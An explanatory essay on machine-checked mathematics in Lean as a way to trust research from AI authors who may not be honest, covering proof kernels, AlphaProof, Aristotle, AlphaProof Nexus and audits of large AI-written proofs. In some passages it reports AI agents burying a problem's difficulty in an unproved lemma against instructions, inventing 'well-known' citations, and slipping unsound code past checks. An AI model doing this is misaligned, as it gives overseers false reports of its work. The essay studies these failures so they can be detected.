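# Machine-checked mathematics as a model for trusting AI-produced research

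## What it means for a computer to check a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement holds in every case. For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check a proof was for other mathematicians to read it. A proof assistant is a program that offers another way. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step. Most AI-produced formal mathematics uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

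Human readers have become the bottleneck in checking new mathematics. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, counts 4,040 new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 6,307 in August. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, and AI may not account for all of the rise. But Craven, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, writes that with AI he could probably produce two papers a day on minor questions in his field, and read them closely enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. The supply of referees has not grown to match. Mathematicians also referee partly because they want others to read their own papers, and AI systems produce more papers without refereeing any in return.

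On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once and claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this industrial pollution. The two computer scientists have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and using it, and they expect that people won't be able to keep up with output on this scale. Peter Woit of Columbia University, whose reaction appears in L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*, made the narrower point that even if all 722 proofs are correct, many experts would have to spend months confirming it.

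Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. People who expect AI systems to do this research foresee the same shortage of readers, and the author may also be one of the systems whose intentions are in doubt. Mathematicians already have a way to accept a result from an author they have no reason to trust. If researchers could put some part of alignment research into a form that can be checked the same way, they could use it without first determining whether the system that wrote it was honest.

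### From a statement to a verdict

First, someone translates a theorem from ordinary prose into Lean's language. The result is the formal statement, which is what Lean will eventually certify. Mathematicians call translating a statement or a whole proof formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it. They rarely start from nothing, because they can import definitions and theorems about, for example, prime numbers or derivatives from Mathlib, Lean's shared, community-reviewed library. According to *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), Mathlib had 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026.

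The next step is to produce the proof, which can be done by any method. A person can write it out in full, but more often the author uses tactics, short commands that run a program to fill in part of the argument. The author can also be an AI system that tries thousands of tactics and keeps whatever works. Every method produces a proof term, which spells out the argument in Lean's most basic vocabulary.

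The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, carries out the last stage. Its method comes from programming. Programming languages attach a type to each value, such as "whole number" or "text", and a compiler rejects a program that puts text where a whole number should go. Lean has a much richer set of types. A statement such as "3 is odd" is itself a type, and its values are the proofs of the statement. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every number n is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. Logicians call this match between statements and types the Curry–Howard correspondence.

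To check a proof, the kernel computes the type of each piece of the term from the types of its parts, then compares the type of the whole term with the formal statement. If the two agree, the kernel accepts the proof. Otherwise it rejects the proof, unless the computer runs out of time or memory first. This clear accept-or-reject result is also a good training signal for AI systems, and Google DeepMind used Lean to build its prover AlphaProof.

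### A short proof, line by line

About the smallest theorem one can write in Lean appears in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

```lean
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The keyword `theorem` declares a theorem named `one_plus_one`. The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. The kernel computes both sides, gets 2 each time, and accepts the proof.

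A slightly longer theorem needs an actual argument. The sum of two odd numbers is even, because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). In Lean:

```lean
def odd  (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
def even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat) (hm : odd m) (hn : odd n) :
    even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
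```

- `def odd` defines the word "odd", in the form that Freer and Subramanian use. `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `Prop` is the type of statements, and `∃` means "there exists". So n is odd when there is a k with n = 2k + 1.
- `def even` does the same for "even", with n = 2k.
- `theorem odd_add_odd` opens the theorem and lists what it takes as given: two natural numbers m and n, a proof `hm` that m is odd, and a proof `hn` that n is odd.
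- `even (m + n)` is the conclusion. The word `by` hands over to tactics.
- `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` unpacks the first assumption. Since m is odd, some number fits the definition; the proof names it a and keeps the equation m = 2a + 1 under the label `ha`.
- `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` does the same for n, with a number b.
- `exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩` finishes. To show that m + n is even, the author must supply a number whose double is m + n, and supplies a + b + 1. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers, then proves that m + n = 2(a + b + 1).

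Suppose the author had mistakenly written a + b in the last line. The required equation would then be m + n = 2(a + b), whose two sides differ by two. `omega` would find no proof of it, and Lean would report an error at that spot. If `omega` had a bug and produced a faulty derivation, the kernel would reject the resulting term.

An author using Lean can write `sorry` in place of a proof, as *The Math Is Haunted*, an online introduction to Lean, does for its opening theorem that 2 = 2. Lean then provisionally accepts the theorem, so people can sketch a long argument and fill in the parts later. Lean marks every theorem that depends on the missing proof, and anyone can check for the mark with a single command.

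### Why the author can be anyone

Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. Freer and Subramanian describe everything outside it as untrusted search, including the tactics, the automation and any AI model that wrote the proof. They compare the arrangement to cryptography, where one party can check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. An incompetent or dishonest author can waste computing time but should not be able to get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks only the proof term.

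This leaves much less code to trust, but a few thousand lines can still contain a mistake, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written independent versions of the kernel in other languages, including nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. A bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry about having one computer check another's work by pointing out that an AI model works by statistics, while a proof checker applies fixed rules literally. That is a fair answer, since the two have little reason to share the same logical errors, but a model under pressure to produce accepted proofs will tend to find whatever flaws the checker has.

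Every proof also has to start somewhere. An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof, and Lean's ordinary mathematics uses three standard ones:

- Propositional extensionality: if two statements each imply the other, Lean may treat them as equal.
- Quotient soundness: if an equivalence relation links two objects, they become equal once mathematicians group the objects by that relation. One can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers in this way, so that (5, 3) and (4, 2) both stand for 2.
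- Choice: from any type that has at least one element, one may take an element without specifying which.

None of these would trouble a working mathematician, but added axioms can be dangerous. An author can declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem to be proved, and the kernel will then accept a one-line proof that cites it. Lean's command `#print axioms` guards against this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, and any `sorry` appears in the same list. The command matters more when the author is an AI. Freer and Subramanian warn that even without aiming to deceive, a language model may find workarounds that get unsound code through the compiler, the simplest being a stray `sorry`.

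According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel's acceptance is meaningful only if the formal statement also corresponds to its intended informal meaning. In the example above, that depends on whether the two `def` lines capture what people mean by "odd" and "even". A reader can check this at a glance, but the same check is much harder for most research mathematics.

### Finding and checking

The arrangement is useful because checking a proof usually takes far less effort than finding one. In the proof about odd numbers, the only step that requires invention is choosing a + b + 1 from infinitely many candidates. Once that expression is written down, the rest of the proof is arithmetic.

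The gap between finding a proof and checking it grows with the proof's length. If a proof has 30 steps and there are 20 possible moves at each step, a blind search would have 20³⁰ sequences to consider, or about 10³⁹, while a checker given the right sequence goes through 30 steps. Good mathematicians and good AI systems don't search blindly, but they still spend most of their effort on failed attempts that don't appear in the finished proof. No general method guarantees success either, and Freer and Subramanian note that the existence of a proof and the ability to find one are entirely separate questions.

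According to Andrew Sutherland's verification log, as reported in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, two independent kernels accepted Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude between early October and mid-November 2026.

Checking takes longer as a proof gets longer and its steps involve more computation. Some proofs include a step that amounts to running a program and observing that it returns "true". The kernel can run such programs, but slowly. Lean also offers `native_decide`, which compiles the program first and can be 10,000 times faster. This tempts authors to use it for heavy computation, but the axiom list then gains an entry for trust in Lean's compiler. Because the compiler is a much larger piece of software than the kernel, the proof loses some of the assurance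 that comes from trusting only a small kernel.

Human refereeing doesn't separate finding from checking this cleanly. An informal proof, one written in ordinary mathematical prose, leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, so a referee has to find those steps before checking them. The extra work is manageable for a short paper.

### Two proofs that strained human checking

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture showed the limits of human refereeing. The conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the familiar pyramid of oranges at a grocer's. Hales's proof combined hundreds of pages of mathematics with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, which draws on Kevin Hartnett's book *The Proof in the Code*, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and could not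 certify the proof as a whole, though they had not found it wrong. Hales then turned to computers to complete the check. He and a team of collaborators finished a full formalization in 2014, using two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle.

Few mathematicians expected this to become normal practice. In November of that year Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, told a panel of prize-winning colleagues that computers might one day check results in place of human referees. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) reports that his predictions drew more incredulity than anything else discussed, including the odds that we live in a simulation.

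The case that did most to change minds about Lean began with a mathematician's doubts about his own proof. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had spent much of 2019 on a theorem in a new theory he was developing, and in 2020 he publicly challenged users of proof assistants to formalize it. He believed the proof but admitted to "some small lingering doubts", a remark that Lean's developers still show in their talks. Johan Commelin led the project, which was named the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Six months after the challenge, The Aperiodical reported that the software had verified the hard part. Commelin's team later completed the rest, with only minor corrections to Scholze's argument.

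Lean's developers add that the team verified the proof, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. Lean displayed what was left to prove at each point, so the team could work on one goal at a time. Scholze compared Lean to an assistant for getting through a thick jungle. The team gained well-founded confidence in an argument they did not fully understand, which is probably the most useful fact about the project for anyone interested in trusting work that no single person can take in. However, they were skilled mathematicians, and Scholze was there to explain what the theorem was supposed to mean.

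### What formalization used to cost

Mathematicians did not demand a machine check for every paper because it takes so much labour. Lean needs every step, including those no author would bother to print, and every definition the steps rely on. Freer and Subramanian point out that a missing piece of Mathlib can be more work to formalize than the theorem that needs it, and may depend on other pieces that are also missing. One project on de Finetti's theorem, a classical result in probability, ran to more than 43,000 lines of Lean, and most of the effort went into measure theory that Mathlib lacked.

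Experts could work quickly under favourable conditions. A team led by Tao, one of the best mathematicians alive, formalized the main result of a 33-page research paper in three weeks, before he and his co-authors had submitted it. The blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* reports this pace as spectacular, but it amounts to eleven pages a week for an entire team.

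The company Theorem Labs estimates in *lf-lean* that one person would need 3 months to translate the 1,276 formal statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean, and another 2.5 years to verify the translations. At 160 working hours a month, this comes to about four hours per statement, for elementary material that somebody had already formalized once. A textbook in ordinary prose would presumably take longer.

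AI systems have sharply reduced the work required. In the same project, AI models translated and verified 97% of the statements on their own. The company's staff did six very hard ones by hand in about two days, and the models completed the rest. The human baseline is the company's own guess, and it has an interest in a large ratio, but AI has also saved time in other projects. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify part of Move, a programming language for smart contracts, in 39,000 lines of Lean. This took him 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and he still had to supply the new proof strategies himself.

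Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalize its proof since 2024, on a five-year grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents completed a formalization in eleven days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the output as 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The company's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, states that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. These are Anthropic's claims about its own model, but others can check them because the code is public, and Buzzard has compiled and checked it himself.

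## How AI systems search for proofs that Lean accepts

Because Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof, an AI system can search for it by any method. Developers have used two main approaches. In one, the system works in Lean from the start and builds the proof tactic by tactic. In the other, a general language model first writes an informal proof, and an AI system then formalizes it. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind entered in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, is the best-known system of the first kind. General models have since overtaken it, but its training is still the simplest example of what a proof checker contributes.

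### Training against the checker

In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, which treats proving as a one-player game. They modelled it on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A position in AlphaProof's game is the set of goals still to be proved in Lean, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain.

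A system that learns by practice needs many problems, and people had written far too few in formal language. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary prose into Lean. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the paper, this produced about 80 million formal statements, an average of 80 per problem and too many for anyone to check by hand.

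The player is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. According to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper, the network first trained on 300 billion tokens (roughly, word fragments). It then trained on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position with the next tactic. Given a new position, the network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the position is.

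A tree search tries several of these suggested tactics in Lean. Some fail, some leave a simpler goal, and some split the goal into several smaller ones. To prove a goal, the search needs only one tactic that works, but if that tactic splits the goal, the search has to prove every part. The network's estimates determine which branch to extend next, so the search can ignore most of the tree.

In training, the network tries to prove a statement in half of its attempts and to disprove it in the other half. Machine translation presumably produces many false statements, and the network can still learn from these by disproving them. The network is trained by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward only when Lean accepts a proof or disproof, and this makes it more likely to choose similar tactics in future.

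The system also has to divide its search time among statements. Each statement starts with a search of 250 simulations, and the limit grows by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000. An undecided statement gets 100 times the weight of one that the system has fully proved, and a disproved statement gets none. Most of the effort therefore goes to statements that the network can't yet settle reliably.

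Lean's main contribution is to keep wrong proofs from being rewarded. If human graders or another language model had given out the rewards, the network could have learned to write persuasive but wrong arguments, which Lean rejects. Lean also checks proofs quickly and without human readers, so DeepMind could reward millions of them.

The network is rewarded for settling the formal statement exactly as written. If a problem is about positive numbers and the translation leaves out the word "positive", the statement may become trivial or false, and the network earns the same reward for proving or disproving it as it would have for the real problem. This does little damage during training, since a proof of the wrong statement is still correct mathematics and good practice for the network. It becomes a serious problem when someone presents such a proof as the solution to the original question.

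### An inequality from the 2020 Olympiad

Hubert and colleagues print several proofs that AlphaProof found, including one for an Olympiad problem from 2020. Four real numbers satisfy a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and add up to 1. The task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

The awkward part is the variable exponents. AlphaProof removes them with a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For non-negative weights that add up to 1, a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding weighted arithmetic mean. AlphaProof uses a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as their weights, which gives

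aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a·a + b·b + c·c + d·d = a² + b² + c² + d².

It is now enough to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1, which contains only ordinary powers. AlphaProof uses `nlinarith` for this step, a tactic that multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination that yields the inequality. AlphaProof also gives the tactic facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints.

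The inventive step is using the same four numbers twice, and the rest is algebra that Lean's automation can finish. A mathematician can follow this proof with a little help, but others in the supplement run to dozens of dense, unexplained lines. AlphaProof was trained to produce correct proofs, with no reward for making them readable.

### Practising on variants of one problem

AlphaProof keeps training while it tries to solve the hardest problems. It generates up to millions of variants of a problem and practises on them until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. It would be very hard with human graders, but Lean can check a proof of a variant without anyone knowing the answer in advance, or even whether the variant is true.

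The supplement gives AlphaProof's success rates on past Olympiad problems at four amounts of computing. A TPU-day is one day of computing on a single TPU, one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
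| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first. The extra computing nearly doubles the success rate in number theory, but AlphaProof still fails on four out of five combinatorics problems. The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from practising on variants, because it has no row for a plain search with 50 or 500 TPU-days.

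### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

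The score was at the silver-medal level, but the systems did not work under contest conditions. People translated the problems into formal language by hand for AlphaProof. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems finished one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others.

AlphaProof also had help with finding answers. Problem 2, for example, asked for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and the answer is the single pair (1, 1). A formal statement has to contain the proposed answer before anyone can prove it correct. A reader in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, quotes the paper's explanation that a public version of Gemini, equipped with Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers. Wrong candidates would have had no proof for Lean to accept, but the right one was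 among them for every problem that needed an answer.

Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, scored the solutions. Gowers called one of AlphaProof's constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". A year later, several systems reached gold-medal level.

### Starting from an informal proof

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level results at that year's Olympiad, with solutions in ordinary prose. OpenAI used a general reasoning model, and DeepMind used a version of Gemini that it had tuned for mathematics. Human judges graded the solutions, and neither company used Lean to certify them. OpenAI's judges were former Olympiad medallists. Human grading is practical for six problems with known solutions, but far less so for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026.

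The company Harmonic reached the same level with formal proofs. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that solved five of the six problems in Lean, and mentions that ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached gold with formal solutions. Harmonic's staff translated the problems by hand, as DeepMind's had done in 2024, but left all the other formalization to Aristotle.

Aristotle combines informal reasoning with a search in Lean:

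1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. The model breaks this proof into lemmas, intermediate results that each need only a short argument.
3. The model translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean reports any errors in these statements, and the model corrects them.
5. A tree search, much like AlphaProof's but with a network of over 200 billion parameters, tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.

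If the search fails to prove the theorem, it gives the model the lemmas it did prove. The model keeps those, adds new ones, and tries again. Harmonic also ran many copies of this process in parallel and retrained the network on its own attempts during the contest.

The first four steps are unreliable. Harmonic writes that the informal proofs usually have gaps and that some of the lemmas are mistranslated. These errors don't harm the final result, because people translated the final theorem by hand. A false lemma can't be proved, and a mistranslated lemma that is still true is at worst useless.

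Problem 4, for example, concerned an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers, and Aristotle's informal proof contained an error that a tired referee might miss. The proof switched between three different meanings of "decreasing": falling at every step, never rising, and falling at some point. Aristotle repaired the error during formalization, keeping the proof's main idea and filling in the missing logic.

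Formalization can also lead a system to a different proof. Problem 1 was about lines through points in a triangle, and a typical solution uses the fact that a line can cross at most two of the triangle's sides. This is easy to see in a drawing but cumbersome to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle instead found an algebraic argument based on permutations that move every element.

Harmonic has a commercial interest in formal proofs, so its case against informal ones calls for some caution. It argues that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard for a person as writing one. Its work with Terence Tao's real analysis textbook supports this, at least for exercises. Tao had written part of the book in Lean, and when Harmonic's system Aristotle worked through a few chapters, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each.

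Researchers can also give Aristotle an informal proof from somewhere else. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a paper on combinatorics, reports that the researchers sometimes left a `sorry` in a Lean file and had Aristotle replace it with a proof, usually with no guidance. At other times they supplied an informal argument with the unfinished Lean file for Aristotle to translate. They went back and forth between the two, improving the prose and rerunning the system. According to the paper, the automation makes the researchers more productive without changing what a reader has to trust. That is true of the proofs, but not of any definitions or main statements that the system translates.

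The informal route lets a system learn from mathematics published in prose, which is far more plentiful than mathematics written in Lean. It also lets the system plan an argument before dealing with Lean's details. But a failed formalization is hard to interpret. The informal proof may be wrong, Mathlib may lack the necessary theory, or the AI system may not be good enough at writing Lean.

### AlphaProof's successor on open problems

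Olympiad problems have known solutions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether formal search can produce new results by trying it on research questions with no known answers. Its framework, AlphaProof Nexus, uses a general language model to direct the search, with the original AlphaProof as an optional tool.

The simplest version, called the basic agent, works like a programmer fixing a broken program. It receives a Lean file with the theorem and a `sorry` where the proof should be. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model edits it again. At the end of each session, the model leaves notes in the file for the next one. Changing the theorem would often be easier than proving it, so the model can edit only marked parts of the file, and a separate program confirms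 at the end that the theorem hasn't changed and that the proof doesn't rely on forbidden axioms.

The full-featured agent adds AlphaProof, which tries to prove or disprove individual steps, and a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Lean helps little in choosing which unfinished proof to work on next, since a proof is either complete or it isn't. A cheaper version of Gemini therefore compares the unfinished proofs with one another and gives them ratings similar to chess ratings. The agent then spends more time on the highly rated ones.

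The main trial used Erdős problems, which are questions posed by Paul Erdős and listed on Thomas Bloom's website. Bloom marks a problem as open when he knows of no published solution. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full-featured agent on all 353 formal statements of these problems that volunteers had written by early February 2026. It proved or disproved nine (2.5%). DeepMind did not pick the problems, but the volunteers probably favoured those that are easy to state in Lean.

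The nine statements come from seven numbered problems. Two are variants of the main question, one of which Erdős never posed. Two others, both parts of problem 12, had been open for 56 years, and several earlier papers had studied them. But after DeepMind published its solutions, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered them.

One of the nine proofs, a short one, concerns the van der Waerden number W(k). If each whole number from 1 to N is coloured red or blue and N is large enough, some k evenly spaced numbers must have the same colour. W(k) is the smallest N that guarantees this. The question was whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent showed that it does by proving that W(k + 1) is always at least W(k) + k.

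- Start with a colouring of the numbers from 1 to W(k) − 1 that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. The definition of W(k) guarantees that there is one.
- Add k more numbers, one at a time. Colour each new number red, unless this would complete a run of k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers. In that case, colour it blue.
- This can go wrong only at a number n that would complete both a red run, with spacing r, and a blue run, with spacing b. Before n, each run already has k numbers of one colour, so it must include at least one of the newly added numbers. It follows that r and b are both smaller than k.
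- Now count back from n. After b steps along the red run, one arrives at n − rb. After r steps along the blue run, one arrives at the same number. It would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

The procedure therefore never gets stuck, and it colours the numbers up to W(k) + k − 1 without creating k + 1 evenly spaced numbers of one colour. A reader can check this neat argument in a few minutes without Lean, a reminder that an open problem may be one that few people have seriously tried to solve.

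### Cost and the basic agent

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but acknowledge that this excludes the cost of finding out which problems the agent could solve. The 344 unsuccessful searches also used computing, each running for up to 3,000 sessions. If every one of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure is certainly more than a few hundred dollars, though it could be higher or lower than this estimate.

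After the main trial, the researchers ran the basic agent on the nine solved statements, and it solved all of them. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on the rest. This surprised the researchers, who had chosen the more complex design because simple loops were doing badly on competition problems when they planned the work.

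The researchers gave the basic agent 100 attempts at each of nine statements they already knew to be solvable. They did not run it on the other 344, so its success rate on the whole set is unknown.

Much of the basic agent's success seems to come from the language model. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller models, the agent solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof on its own also solved none, with about 64 TPU-hours per problem. It ran without the practice on problem variants that had made it stronger at the Olympiad. Even so, a general model that can read Lean's error messages now does well on problems where a plain AlphaProof search fails. The Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 are a much larger example of this shift from specialized provers to general models.

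The second trial used the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number sequences and their properties. Gemini selected 500 suitable conjectures from 2,649 and translated them into Lean, and 492 remained after a software update. To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that passed a manual review for accurate translation and novelty.

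Gemini had left out famous problems and chosen conjectures that looked like good candidates for automatic proof, so the 9% success rate doesn't mean that the agent is better at integer sequences than at Erdős problems. Checking the first few terms is only a partial test, because two different sequences can begin in the same way, so the researchers still had to read the statements themselves.

### Reading the failures

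Tsoukalas and colleagues also read the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a random sample of the problems that the agent failed to solve, and found two recurring faults. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty of the problem into a single lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words, and had left that lemma as a `sorry`. The researchers explicitly told it not to do this, but it continued. In several other cases the agent left a lemma unproved, claiming that the result was well known in the literature, but the researchers checked and found that it had made these results up.

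A referee could miss either fault in an informal proof. Referees may well accept a citation of a known result without looking it up, and a restated theorem can be hard to recognize in a long argument. In Lean, each fault leaves a visible `sorry`, so the agent could not report the problem as solved.

The ratings were less reliable. The model that compared the unfinished proofs was told to mark down any that left out the central idea, yet proofs with this fault were ranked highest. All the attempts at these problems had failed, so the model may only have been choosing the least bad ones. But a system that relied on its ratings alone would have had no clear sign that anything was wrong. This is a reason for caution about having one AI system judge another's research where no proof checker is available.

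Most of the agent's successes were in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often break into manageable parts. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that most Erdős problems remain beyond it, as do problems that require extensive new theory. Later systems have gone much further, but a stronger prover would not avoid one kind of error in the agent's record. In two of the nine solved cases, the agent first settled a version of the question that used the wrong notion of density, a measure of how common a set's members are among the whole numbers. Lean accepted those proofs too, and the statements had to change before the agent could answer what Erdős had probably meant to ask.

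## How a machine-checked proof is audited

The claim that Lean has checked a proof can be true and still mislead. The code may prove a weaker theorem than the one in the announcement, depend on an added axiom, or exploit a bug in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who compiled and checked Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, explains how to test such claims in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He recommends asking four questions, above all when an AI system wrote the code:

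1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

How carefully a proof needs to be audited depends on its author. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers call a proof attempt honest if it aims to be valid, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if the code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. They count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. In everyday work with honest proofs, a user can rely on the blue check marks that appear beside finished theorems in the editor. For anything that might be malicious, the developers recommend a program called `comparator`, which they describe as the gold standard.

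### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026, eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website claiming a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians now had a famous case to try the questions on.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number, and these are called the trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part ½, so these zeros all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. If true, the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected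 value.

Alpöge released only Lean code, without a conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he withheld it because he considered it unreadable.

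The note sketches the method only in fragments. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, which means they equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaces it with a sequence of transformations and credits Claude with determining the sequence's length. He admits that his account of Claude's part, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". A referee who received only this note would have had almost nothing to check.

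### Is the formal statement the right one?

A person has to answer the first question by reading. This statement, adapted from an example of Buzzard's, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, so x = y = z = 0 with k = 3 is a counterexample to the statement. Lean still compiles the false statement because it is well-formed, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

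Anyone who knows both Lean and the mathematics would notice this at once. Learning enough Lean to check a formalization doesn't take long, at least in one's own field. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about ten hours of classes prepared him to check that AI systems had formalized his research papers correctly, and he thinks he was probably the worst student in the class.

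Auditing takes more work when a statement depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. But a successful proof does not rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

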